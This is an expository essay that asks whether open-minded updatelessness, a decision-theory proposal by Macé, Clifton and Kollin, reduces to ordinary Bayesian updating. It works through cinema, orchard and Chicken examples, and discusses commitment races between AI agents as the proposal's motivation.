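# Does open-minded updatelessness collapse into ordinary updating?

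## Updateless choice and hypotheses the agent had not conceived

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Like other updateless views, it holds that an agent should sometimes disregard what it has observed and keep to the plan that looked best beforehand. That plan may be a bad one if the agent overlooked some possibilities when making it. In July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed in *Open-minded updatelessness* that when a new possibility occurs to the agent, it should revise the probabilities it started from and then follow the plan it should have picked at the start. Critics reply that changing probabilities in the middle of a problem is updating, whatever the agent calls it. Whether they are right depends on how this revising differs from conditioning, the standard way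 of changing one's probabilities.

### Probabilities, acts and policies

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of a person who wonders whether to go to the local cinema, which shows one foreign film each evening. She thinks the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. Her prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before making any observation in the problem at hand. Suppose it looks like this:

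| | Thriller | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| German | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A neighbour, who always knows the language but never the genre, now mentions that tonight's film is German. Conditioning on an observation E means replacing P(A) with P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). The probability of "comedy" therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.6, or one third. Both French possibilities drop to zero, and the two German ones grow until they sum to one, with the thriller still twice as likely as the comedy.

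An act is a single thing done in a single situation, such as going to the cinema after hearing "German". Its expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a comedy is worth 4 to her, a thriller −3 and an evening at home 0. Before the neighbour spoke, going out had an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so she would have gone. Afterwards it has an expected utility of 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 3, about −0.67, so she stays at home. The updating rule is to condition on everything observed and then take the act with the highest expected utility.

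A policy is a complete plan, with an act for each situation the agent might find itself in. The moviegoer has four of them: always go, never go, go only on hearing "French", go only on hearing "German". An updateless agent ranks policies instead of acts, and ranks them by its prior. In the notation of Macé and colleagues, it follows the policy σ that maximises

U(σ) = Σₒ p(σ → o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, p(σ → o) is the probability of o supposing the agent follows σ, and u(o) is the value of o. Going only for a French film scores 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. Always going scores 0.5, never going 0, and going only for a German film −0.4. So the updateless moviegoer, on hearing "German", stays at home as well.

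The two methods agree because each act contributes separately to a policy's score, and conditioning only rescales that contribution. Going out on hearing "German" adds −0.4 to the score of any policy that includes it, whatever she would do on hearing "French". Conditioning divides that figure by 0.6, the probability of hearing "German", which gives the −0.67 above. Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two acts scores higher. She can therefore build the best policy one situation at a time, and in each situation the best act will be the one conditioning selects.

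### Why anyone would want to be updateless

That piecemeal method fails under cross-branch dependence, where the payoff or probability of one course of events depends on what the agent would do in another. This dependence usually arises because someone predicts what the agent will do and responds to the prediction.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia-style article on LessWrong, gives the example of a threat. Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Bob steals something small. Revenge would harm her too, and the theft has already happened, so an Alice who updates on the theft lets it go. But Bob may have known that she would. Suppose Alice loses 10 from the theft and a further 20 if she takes revenge, and Bob steals with probability 0.9 from people who let thefts go but only 0.1 from people who retaliate. Evaluated from the prior, the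 policy of retaliating has an expected value of 0.1 × (−30) = −3, and the policy of letting go has an expected value of 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Once the theft has taken place, retaliating gives −30 and letting go gives −10. An updateless Alice therefore retaliates where an updating Alice does not, and she loses less on average, although she loses more if she is robbed.

An agent that updates in such problems will also refuse to take actions that it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor asks the agent for money because the agent has lost a coin toss.

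Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave the first description of an updateless theory. That version used the prior to score each act separately, and Dai soon found a fault in it. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent that scores single acts can settle on $10 if it expects that it would have chosen $10 after the other result. The rule above ranges over whole policies because an agent that scores those always takes the $20.

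All of this depends heavily on the prior. Observations can correct an updating agent that starts with a poor prior, provided that prior gave the truth some probability. An updateless agent still gives possibilities it has seen to be false the weight they had in its prior. Abram Demski (2024) points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that textbook problems hide this difficulty by stipulating that the agent's prior describes the situation correctly.

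### Possibilities that are not on the list

A prior can be bad because it gives a possibility too little weight or because it leaves the possibility out. Conditioning does not add possibilities that the prior left out.

Macé and colleagues mention someone who plays a board game without knowing one of its crucial rules, and discovers the rule in mid-game. A second player, who has read the rule but thinks it will almost never apply, assigns a low probability to the situation in which it does. Her plan already allows for that situation, and conditioning will raise its probability if she sees signs of it. The first player never assigned the situation a probability, so conditioning has nothing to raise. The possibilities she started with had a total probability of one, and conditioning can only eliminate some of them and scale up the rest. Steele and Stefánsson describe the contrast in terms of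 the "possibility space", the set of ways the world might be over which an agent spreads its probabilities. Ordinary learning moves probability around within this space, whereas awareness growth, which is coming to conceive of a possibility that was missing from the agent's set of hypotheses, changes the space itself.

It is tempting to say that the first player gave the rule probability zero. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that this is a different state of mind, and that it leads to different choices. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and can choose among three contracts:

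- Under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit.
- Under contract 2, the seller bears it.
- Under contract 3, the seller bears it too, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes.

A buyer who is certain of no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but will avoid contract 3, since she expects to pay the extra. A buyer who is certain of a lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 and will avoid 1. A buyer who missed the clause about lawsuits, and never thought of a lawsuit, is indifferent among all three. No assignment of probabilities produces that pattern, because "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" cannot both have probability zero.

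In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness broadly. An agent is aware of a possibility in a given decision if and only if she could take it into account at that moment, without gathering evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, a traveller who forgets that trains run late is unaware of the possible delay, even though she has known about late trains all her life.

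An agent may also suspect that its list is incomplete and add a catch-all hypothesis that something it has not thought of is true. The catch-all does not identify the missing hypotheses, so the agent still cannot assign probability to any of them individually. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that an agent could shift a little probability onto the models of the world it was leaving out if it knew which ones they were.

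### The 2023 proposal

Macé and colleagues took up the problem because they were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI). When agents bargain or threaten one another, the one that commits first often gains, because the others then have to adapt. This can produce a commitment race, in which each side binds itself as early as it can. An early AGI in such a race might adopt an updateless policy before it had thought of everything that mattered. For instance, it might never have considered that a bargaining partner could hold an unfamiliar view of fairness and refuse to compromise on it. Macé and colleagues wanted to keep AI systems from making such catastrophic commitments, so they set out to map the ways an updateless agent could deal with growing awareness.

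Their definitions refer to time 0, the point before any observation from which the updateless agent evaluates policies. The simplest way for such an agent to handle a new possibility is to be closed-minded, which means ignoring awareness growth and keeping its original plan. This is a kind of consistency, but Macé and colleagues call the approach clearly undesirable when the prior omits something important. Sometimes the agent can't even follow its plan. The newly discovered board-game rule might forbid the planned move, and the player would then have to fall back on something else, perhaps the nearest legal plan.

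The alternative begins with what they call open-minded priors. An agent has these if, whenever its awareness grows, it revises its prior to the one it now judges it should have assigned at time 0 over everything it can now conceive of. The agent asks what the right starting probabilities would have been, not what its earlier self would have thought about the new hypothesis, since that earlier self had not conceived of it.

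They deliberately leave open what makes starting probabilities right. They like the idea of an agent that has general principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities and reapplies them whenever the set grows. One such principle would give every hypothesis equal probability, though they offer it only as an unrealistic illustration. Reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses, is a more popular partial answer. The principles may themselves change as the agent reflects. One of the three later wrote, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that the original idea covered revisions prompted both by new possibilities and by philosophical reflection on how to set priors.

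The full proposal is called ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, where "ex ante" means "before the event". An agent satisfies it up to a given point if, every time its awareness grew, it had open-minded priors and began to follow the best available policy as judged from the hypothetical standpoint of time 0. A policy is available if it matches what the agent has done so far, so a chess player who opened by moving a pawn cannot switch to a plan that opens with a knight. Macé and colleagues also define a more guarded version, in which the agent returns to its old plan whenever revising it would let an adversary profit from having widened the agent's awareness. They prefer the first version because they think the guarded one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

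They also anticipate the suspicion that this is all updating. When they speak of revising a prior, they mean specifying a new prior over a set of propositions that includes some the agent had never conceived of, and they write that "we are not talking about Bayesian conditionalization".

### Three agents

The moviegoer can show what the proposal comes to in practice. She has heard that the film is German and is about to stay at home, as planned, when it occurs to her that it could be a drama. She likes dramas; one would be worth 3. Her revised prior is the prior she now thinks she should have had at time 0, over all the hypotheses she can now conceive of. Suppose it is this:

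| | Thriller | Comedy | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| German | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new column and stays in.

If she is an updating agent, she adopts the revised prior, conditions it on everything she has observed, and takes the act that is then best. Conditioning eliminates the French row and changes the probabilities in the German row to 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Going out is then worth (−6 + 4 + 12)/7, or about 1.43, so she goes out.

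If she is an open-minded agent, she adopts the revised prior without conditioning it on observations, so the French row stays in the calculation. She then follows the policy that scores best on that prior. Going whatever the neighbour reports scores 1.75, going only for a German film scores 1.0, going only for a French one scores 0.75, and never going scores 0. The first policy is best, so she goes too.

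| Agent | Adopts the revised prior | Conditions on what it observed | Tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | no | no | stays in |
| Open-minded | yes | no | goes out |
| Updating | yes | yes | goes out |

The updating agent gets the same revised prior as the open-minded one. An agent that only conditioned its old prior could never give dramas any probability. It would lose to the open-minded agent because it lacked a hypothesis, and we would learn nothing about conditioning. When both agents have the same hypotheses, starting probabilities and values, they differ only in whether they rule out the possibilities they have observed to be false.

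In the cinema example, striking out the excluded rows only changes the scale, because 1.0 is divided by 0.7, the revised probability of a German film, to give 1.43. This would no longer hold if the manager chose the film's language by predicting what the agent would do on hearing "German". The French row would then matter to the open-minded agent's choice that evening, but the updating agent would already have discarded it.

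## The objection, and four things "collapse" could mean

From the outside, an open-minded agent looks much like an updating one. It settles on a plan, encounters something unexpected, changes the probabilities it uses to judge plans, and drops the plan. But an updateless agent benefits from committing to a plan only if others expect it to follow through. If a surprise can make it drop the plan, others can get it to do so by arranging one.

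Suppose Alice has resolved to beat up anyone who steals from her. Bob steals something and then mentions that his brothers would avenge him, a possibility she had never considered. If Alice now judges that she should never have adopted the policy, she lets him go, exactly as she would if she were an ordinary updater. If Bob foresees this, he has little reason not to steal.

Daniel Kokotajlo made the sharpest version of the objection in a comment on the 2023 proposal. The proposal raises a concern about commitment races, which Kokotajlo had described in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). On Kokotajlo's reading, the proposal labels some changes in probability "updates" and others "awareness growth". The agent then works out what it would believe if it had made no updates but had kept all its awareness growth, and follows the policy that looks best on those beliefs. "What if anything does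 this buy us?" Kokotajlo asked. The race would continue, since an agent could still gain by making a threat that its rival had never imagined and letting the rival find out. Even agents that ignore all evidence have to build up their hypotheses by thinking, and they can race over that too.

Kokotajlo conceded it was plausible that an agent's revised prior is harder to shift than the probabilities of an agent that conditions, because behaviour the first agent had already allowed for does not change its prior. But Kokotajlo wanted to see how much of the problem this solved.

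One of the people who proposed open-minded updatelessness answered that it lets an agent make the choices it would have wanted to make had it been fully aware from the start. It would also give other agents an incentive to reveal only possibilities that the agent would have wanted to know about at the outset. This explains what open-minded agents are aiming for, but it won't satisfy a critic who doubts that a new hypothesis should be treated differently from new evidence.

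### Four readings of the charge

The word "collapse" covers several complaints here, and they call for different replies.

One complaint, about beliefs, is that revising the prior is just conditioning under another name. The simple form of this complaint fails because conditioning could never have given the moviegoer's dramas any probability. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* contains a cleverer form, which Demski attributes to an imaginary interlocutor. Suppose an agent with probabilities P trusts some other probabilities Q more than its own. By the reflection principle, P(A given that Q assigns A probability q) = q. The agent can therefore treat the contents of Q as another observation and condition on them. If Q is the revised prior, the interlocutor concludes, there is "no need for an extra change-of-prior process".

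Demski replies that P would have to contain a description of every form Q might take, and Q may be as large as P or larger. Unawareness makes the difficulty worse. A moviegoer who has never thought of dramas can't list, among her possible future priors, one that gives dramas a probability of 0.5.

A different complaint is that the two agents always make the same choices, whatever goes on inside them. Showing that their beliefs change by different routes does not answer this. In *Why (and Why Not) Bayesian Updating*, Wei Dai describes an agent that learns A and then uses P(A and x) where a conditioning agent would use P(A and x) divided by P(A). Its probabilities can only shrink as it learns, and they soon add up to much less than one. Yet it ranks every pair of acts just as the conditioning agent does, because dividing by P(A) would change only the scale, as in the cinema example. To refute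 the complaint, a defender of open-mindedness needs a problem in which the two agents act differently.

"Collapse" could also mean that observations leak into the revised prior. Macé and colleagues write that open-minded agents revise their priors "by their current (post-awareness-growth) lights", which include everything the agents have observed. An agent has to set those observations aside when it asks what its starting probabilities should have been, and it may fail to do so.

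The cinema example shows how hard a leak would be to detect. Before she thought of dramas, the moviegoer gave a German film a probability of 0.6. Her revised prior gives it 0.7, because she made a German drama four times as likely as a French one. She may have done this because she knows that German distributors supply most of the dramas in town, or because she has just heard that tonight's film is German and finds a German drama easier to imagine. The table looks the same either way. If the leak were total, the French row would be empty and she would in effect be an updating agent. Thought experiments are of limited use against this objection, since whoever writes one stipulates the revised prior and can also stipulate that nothing leaked into it.

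The last complaint is about what justifies open-minded updatelessness. A critic could raise it even after granting that the two agents believe and act differently and that the revised prior is free of evidence. The open-minded agent replaces its old prior because it formed that prior in ignorance and now knows better. But observations remove ignorance too. If knowing better is a good reason to reconsider a plan, it seems to support updating in full, and if it isn't, the agent should have been closed-minded and kept its old prior.

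Demski's dialogue gives this critic some support. The interlocutor says that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its present situation only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that this is true of an agent that trusts its prior, but that a reason that looks good according to the prior may not be good. The critic can then ask why an open-minded agent, which has just found its prior bad enough to replace, should trust the replacement enough to make sacrifices for the sake of events it knows did not happen.

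Answering one of these complaints does not answer the others. Macé and colleagues say that they do not mean conditioning, but this addresses only the complaint about beliefs. A problem in which the two agents act differently would defeat the complaint about choices, but it would strengthen the complaint about reasons if the open-minded agent could not justify the difference. Even a good justification would not help an agent whose evidence had leaked into its prior.

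### Where the two agents have to agree

For a large class of problems, arithmetic settles the complaint about choices in the critics' favour. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, split expected utility into one piece for each thing the agent might observe. Applied to a policy σ, their formula reads

U(σ) = Σ_E P(E | σ) × V(σ, E).

Here E ranges over the possible observations, of which the agent will make exactly one. P(E | σ) is the probability of observing E if the agent follows σ, and V(σ, E) is the payoff it can expect if it follows σ and observes E. This much is true of any decision problem. Now add two conditions:

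- The probability of each observation does not depend on the policy, so that P(E | σ) is simply P(E).
- The expected payoff after E depends only on the act that the policy prescribes there. Calling that act σ(E), we can write V(σ(E), E) in place of V(σ, E).

The formula becomes

U(σ) = Σ_E P(E) × V(σ(E), E).

Each term now contains a single choice, and no choice appears in two terms. Like the moviegoer, the open-minded agent can therefore build its policy one observation at a time, by maximizing each term separately. The updating agent observes E and then chooses the act a that maximizes V(a, E). P(E) only rescales the term, so the same act, or set of tied acts, is best for both agents.

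The argument doesn't depend on when the agent acquired its prior, so it also applies after awareness growth. An open-minded agent can choose only among policies that fit its past acts, but an updating agent can't undo its past acts either, so this restriction doesn't make them differ. In a problem with several stages, an early act may affect what the agent sees later. The two agents still agree if that influence stays within a single course of events, as one can check by working backwards from the last decision.

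Here is an example with two observations. Each morning a fruit grower sees whether her barometer is falling or rising, and then either picks her crop or waits a day. Picking is worth 6 whatever the weather. Waiting is worth 10 if the next day is dry and 5 if it rains. A falling barometer makes rain twice as likely as a dry day, so even then waiting is worth (10 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 6.67, and she plans to wait whatever the barometer does. One morning, with the barometer falling, it occurs to her for the first time that hail could destroy the crop, which would make waiting worth 0. Her revised prior is this:

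| | Dry | Rain | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rising | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If she is an updating agent, she conditions on the falling barometer. The probabilities in that row become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and waiting is worth 2.5 + 2.5 + 0 = 5. Picking is worth 6, so she picks.

If she is open-minded, she keeps both rows and works out what each choice would add to the score of a policy:

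| | Pick | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Rising | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 4.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 5.0 |

Waiting only when the barometer rises scores 2.4 + 5.0 = 7.4. Always waiting scores 7.0, always picking scores 6.0, and waiting only when it falls scores 5.6. The first policy scores highest, so she too picks when the barometer falls, and only a closed-minded grower would leave the fruit on the trees.

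Economists routinely rely on this agreement. They call an agent dynamically consistent if its choices after an observation follow the plan it made beforehand. Hanany and Klibanoff explain in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) that dynamic consistency is the main justification for conditioning, since an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if and only if it conditions. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) applies the point to someone who receives messages from an interested party. If she maximises expected utility and conditions, it makes no difference whether she chooses her responses in advance or waits for each message.

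*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a result that can help the critics even more. An analyst can represent any dynamically consistent expected-utility maximiser as someone who conditions, though perhaps with mistaken beliefs about how the signals arise. So an observer who saw only the grower's choices could describe her as updating, even if she had never conditioned on anything.

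All this assumes that the agent has a single prior. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a gambler who has a range of them. An urn holds 120 balls, of which forty are black and the other eighty are red and yellow in unknown proportions. The gambler thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12, and she judges each bet by its worst case. She can bet on black or on red, and a winning bet pays 1. If yellow pays nothing on either bet, she prefers black, which has a chance of 1/3, to red, which might have only 1/4. If yellow pays 1 on both bets, she prefers red, because red and yellow together have a chance of exactly 2/3, while black and yellow might have only 7/12. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she conditions every probability in her range, the worst-case chance is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so she bets on black in both cases. In the second case she thereby abandons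 her plan to bet on red, even though the example involves no predictor. The open-minded and updating agents each have one definite revised prior, so this effect cannot make them act differently. But an agent with only a vague idea of how likely its new hypothesis was might be in the gambler's position.

When the prior is definite and both conditions hold, the two agents' choices do collapse into one another. The open-minded agent loses nothing by this, because both agents get the best result that the revised prior allows. Demski and colleagues would expect this, since they hold that an updateless agent "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to".

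### What a test case needs

A problem can separate the agents only if it breaks one of the two conditions, so it needs cross-branch dependence. Alice's original threat broke the condition on probabilities, because her policy affected how likely Bob was to steal. Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition on payoffs.

The foundations of the standard theory include the same assumption. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) derived expected utility and conditioning together from a set of axioms. One of them, which Ghirardato calls consequentialism, requires an agent that has learned A to rank acts only by what they yield where A is true. Dai observes that counterfactual mugging violates this axiom.

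A small change to the orchard example makes the open-minded grower and the updating grower act differently. Suppose a wholesaler prefers growers who let their fruit ripen in doubtful weather, and is good at identifying them. On days when the barometer rises, the wholesaler pays a premium of 1 to any grower who would have waited had it fallen. Always waiting now scores 7.0 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6, which beats the 7.4 for waiting only when the barometer rises. So when the barometer falls, the open-minded grower waits, while the updating grower picks because picking is worth 6, waiting is worth 5, and the wholesaler pays no premium that day.

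The dependence also has to be strong enough. If the grower waits when the barometer is falling, she loses 1 with probability 0.4 and gains the premium with probability 0.6. A premium of 0.5 would add only 0.3 to her score, less than the 0.4 she gives up, so both growers would pick. They act differently only if the premium exceeds two thirds.

The orchard also shows when leakage matters. Without the wholesaler, seeing the barometer fall could scale up the whole "falling" row of the grower's revised prior without changing her choice, since P(E) doesn't affect which act is best after E. With the wholesaler's premium at 1, she waits only if her revised prior puts the chance of a falling barometer below one half. If seeing it fall raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.55, she picks, as an updating agent would, even though she never decided to condition.

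Even when someone is predicting the agent, some of its observations may affect its choice in the ordinary way. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor, Omega, tosses a biased coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega considers paying the agent $100. The agent initially thinks every possible bias is equally likely, but it watches some practice tosses before the real one. If it sees ten tosses, all heads, it then puts the chance of heads on the real toss at 11/12.

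Suppose that, on tails, Omega pays if the agent would have handed over the $10 after seeing those same practice tosses. A policy of paying after ten heads is worth 1/12 × 100 − 11/12 × 10, or about −$0.83, each time the situation arises. The updateless agent therefore refuses to pay, and it has used the practice tosses just as an updating agent would. It would pay if the chance of heads were below 10/11.

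Suppose instead that Omega gives the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the money, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten heads then makes the reward more likely whatever the practice tosses show. Before any tosses, tails on the real toss had a probability of one half, so the updateless agent pays, and the ten heads make no difference. An updating agent refuses under both arrangements, because it knows by the time Omega asks for money that the real toss came up heads.

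The updateless agent has the same prior and sees the same tosses each time, but its choice changes because Omega responds to different hypothetical choices. A test of open-mindedness therefore has to specify both the agent's revised prior and which of its hypothetical choices affect its payoffs.

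## Chicken against a kind of opponent the agent had not imagined

Chicken is a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going, or "dares", loses a little. If both dare, they crash. Kokotajlo used this game to explain commitment races because the first driver to throw out the steering wheel leaves the other little choice but to swerve. Macé and colleagues made Chicken the main example of their 2023 proposal and added an opponent the agent has never thought of. The example contains cross-branch dependence, so the open-minded agent and the updating agent can act differently in it, depending on a single number.

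### Two kinds of predictor

One driver is a predictor that perfectly foresees what the other driver, Alice, would do in any situation. The predictor moves first, either swerving or daring, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. They could also both swerve, but Alice never wants that, because she does best by daring once the predictor has swerved.

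Only two of Alice's policies matter. She can always dare, or she can yield, which means daring if the predictor swerves and swerving if it dares. A normal predictor wants to win but would rather lose than crash, so it swerves if it foresees that she will always dare and dares if it foresees that she will yield. Against such a predictor, always daring gets her 0 and yielding gets her −1. But once a predictor has dared, swerving is better for her than daring by 9. The probability of her observing a dare depends on her policy, because the predictor responds to what she would do after one.

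Macé and colleagues call a predictor "crazy" if it dares regardless of Alice's policy. This includes a predictor that dares by mistake, because it has misjudged Alice, or because it evolved a preference for crashing. They suggest that someone with an unfamiliar view of fairness could play the same role in real bargaining.

Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice is aware of both types from the start, her two policies score

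U(always dare) = p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p

U(yield) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = −1.

If she yields, she loses 1 against either type, since both will dare. If she always dares, she loses nothing against a normal predictor and 10 against a crazy one. Always daring is better when 10p is less than 1, where p is the probability that the predictor is crazy, so the threshold is p = 1/10. This is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from crashing. If she lost 100 in a crash, the threshold would be 1/100.

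### The dare she did not expect

Suppose Alice starts the game without having conceived of crazy predictors. She thinks a predictor that foresees her daring will certainly swerve. She therefore plans to always dare, expecting to score 0, the best possible result, but the predictor dares too.

She cannot update her old prior on the dare by conditioning, because she had assigned it a probability of zero given her plan, and conditioning would require dividing by zero. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her think of crazy predictors, though they mention that she might instead doubt her senses. A commenter called Dagon suggested that she should have reserved some probability for opponents she had not thought of. That might have made her more cautious at the outset, but it would not settle what to do now that she has thought of one.

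To keep track of her awareness, Macé and colleagues distinguish three situations in which Alice could have to move:

- She has seen the predictor swerve and knows only of normal predictors.
- She has seen it dare and still knows only of normal predictors.
- She has seen it dare and has thought of crazy ones.

By assumption, a dare always brings the new hypothesis to mind, so she never has to choose in the middle situation. Her policy still assigns an act to each of the three situations, and a normal predictor foresees all three acts. It therefore knows what she will do once she is aware of the new hypothesis, even though at the start she does not know there is anything to become aware of. A plan she would abandon on thinking of that hypothesis does not deter the predictor.

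Once Alice is aware of the crazy type, she needs a revised prior, and p is now the probability she thinks she should have given that type at time 0. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new hypothesis and dares. If she is an updating agent, she conditions on the predictor's dare and swerves, because swerving loses 1 and daring loses 10, whichever type the predictor is. Her choice depends on p only if she is open-minded, in which case she compares −10p with −1.

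| Agent | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | dares (−0.5) | dares (−5) |
| Open-minded | dares (−0.5) | swerves (−1) |
| Updating | swerves (−1) | swerves (−1) |

The figures in brackets are the scores of each agent's policy on the revised prior, before the predictor moves. At 0.05, the open-minded and updating agents have the same hypotheses, revised prior and observation, but act differently. This refutes the complaint that they always make the same choices.

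When p is 0.5, the value Macé and colleagues use for illustration, the open-minded agent acts exactly like the updating one. That value comes from their deliberately unrealistic principle of equal probabilities, and they suggest that Alice would do better to consider what evolutionary processes might have shaped her opponents. But their discussion of how an adversary could exploit her also assumes that p is above 1/10, and in that range the open-minded agent still acts exactly like the updating one. It does act differently from the closed-minded agent, which was the contrast they were trying to draw. Since Alice has only two acts to choose from after a dare, no value of p could make all three agents act differently from one another.

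The result at one half also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for a crash were −1.5 instead of −10, the threshold would rise to two thirds, and at p = 0.5 the open-minded Alice would dare, scoring −0.75, while an updating agent would score −1.

With the original payoffs, the open-minded agent scores the higher of −10p and −1. Below the threshold of p = 0.1, she beats the updating agent by 1 − 10p and ties with the closed-minded one. Above it, she beats the closed-minded agent by 10p − 1 and ties with the updating one. She never does worse than either under the revised prior, but this is guaranteed because she chooses the policy that scores best under that prior.

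### What daring costs

When the open-minded Alice at p = 0.05 makes her decision, the predictor has already dared. She knows that she will dare too, and that a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she knows she is facing a crazy one. She still dares, crashes and loses 10, when she could have swerved and lost 1.

This happens every time she has to carry out the policy, because only crazy predictors ever dare against her. In a hundred games with the two types in the proportions she expects, she meets 95 normal predictors, which all swerve, and five crazy ones, which all crash into her, so she loses 50 in total. An updating Alice would lose 1 in every game, or 100 in total, because the normal predictors would dare against her too.

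The open-minded agent gets this benefit in the 95 games in which the predictor swerved, and in those games she never conceives of crazy predictors. Her way of responding to the new hypothesis helps her only when the hypothesis doesn't occur to her, and she crashes when it does. A closed-minded Alice would have the same record. Below the threshold, the advantage over updating comes from the updateless part of the proposal. Open-mindedness has only let her check that she should still follow her original plan given the new possibility.

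Updateless agents often accept losses of this sort, as Alice does when she takes revenge on a thief. They usually defend this by saying that they would have accepted the risk beforehand. The driver's defence is weaker, since she planned to dare only because she thought it could not lead to a crash. She has to say that she would have accepted a 5 per cent risk of crashing if she had been able to conceive of one.

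She also needs to estimate p accurately. An updating agent loses 1 whatever the proportion of crazy predictors, so it never has to estimate it. If the true proportion is 0.3 and Alice's revised prior gives it as 0.05, she will lose 3 on average. And she has to estimate the prior probability that a predictor is crazy just after watching one dare, which is strong evidence that it is crazy.

### An opponent that profits from making her aware

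Above the threshold, Alice doesn't crash, but she becomes easier to beat. Suppose p = 0.5 and the predictor is normal. It foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. If she had been unable to think of crazy predictors, she would have dared in return, and the predictor would have foreseen that and swerved.

Macé and colleagues call an agent "awareness growth-exploitable" if, for some priors and some type of adversary, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then considers best do strictly worse against that type of adversary than the ones it would have followed before. The open-minded Alice meets both conditions whenever p is above 1/10. A normal predictor's best policy is to dare, which makes her aware of crazy predictors. The yielding policy she now prefers gets −1 against a normal predictor,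 while her old policy of always daring would have got 0.

By her own standards, she is right to yield. Yielding is worse for her if the predictor is normal but much better if it is crazy, and at p = 0.5 it is better overall. Macé and colleagues show that this conflict has no general solution. If an adversary can tell the agent something that changes its mind about which policy is best, the change may hurt the agent in the cases where the adversary tells it, yet still be right across all cases. The agent must then either let itself be exploited or follow a policy it considers worse.

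Under the guarded version of their proposal, which they call "unexploitable", the agent goes back to its old plan in such cases, so in Chicken it always dares. At p = 0.5, it gains 1 in the half of the games where the predictor is normal, because that predictor now swerves, and loses an extra 9 in the other half, so on average it is worse off by 4.

The variant loses Alice 10p − 1 on average, which is small when p is just above the threshold. At p = 0.12, for example, she would give up only 0.2 on average in return for never letting a normal predictor exploit her. Macé and colleagues still reject the variant, because it avoids exploitation even when the agent judges being exploited to be the lesser evil. The variant is also dangerous in practice, because if Alice does meet a crazy predictor, she will become aware of the type, know that her policy is bad by her present prior, and have to follow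 it anyway.

An agent might prefer to give up open-mindedness before any of this happens, by locking in its current plan. Macé and colleagues think it could have reason to if, for instance, other agents found a fixed policy easier to simulate and so took it more seriously. Clifton, one of the three, argues in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, that such a choice need not count against the theory. If an open-minded agent knows of specific ways others might punish it for staying open-minded, and gives them enough weight, it can follow the theory and still choose to stop being open-minded. In Chicken, the possibility of exploitation would not be enough to justify locking in the current plan. An Alice who knew about both types and put p at 0.5 would still choose to yield if someone offered to lock in her plan at time 0.

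### Threats that the victim has not thought of

This kind of exploitation underlies Kokotajlo's complaint about threats the victim had never imagined. An open-minded victim doesn't condition on the threat, but it gives in when its awareness grows. This seemed to Kokotajlo no better than the weakness of an updating agent, which gives in because it has observed the threat. After all, someone who had known from the beginning that the threat was coming would also have wanted to give in.

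The proposers reply that being aware a threat is possible differs from being certain of it. The open-minded Alice asks what she would have done had she known that some predictors always dare, and how common they are. She doesn't ask what she would have done had she known that this predictor was going to dare, which would amount to conditioning on the dare. If such predictors are common, a fully aware Alice would have yielded too, and the normal predictors would still have taken advantage of her. So the exploitation, the proposers argued, is no worse than what a fully aware agent would accept, and anyone who objects to it would seem to be saying that agents should never swerve, no matter how likely they think it is that their opponent is crazy.

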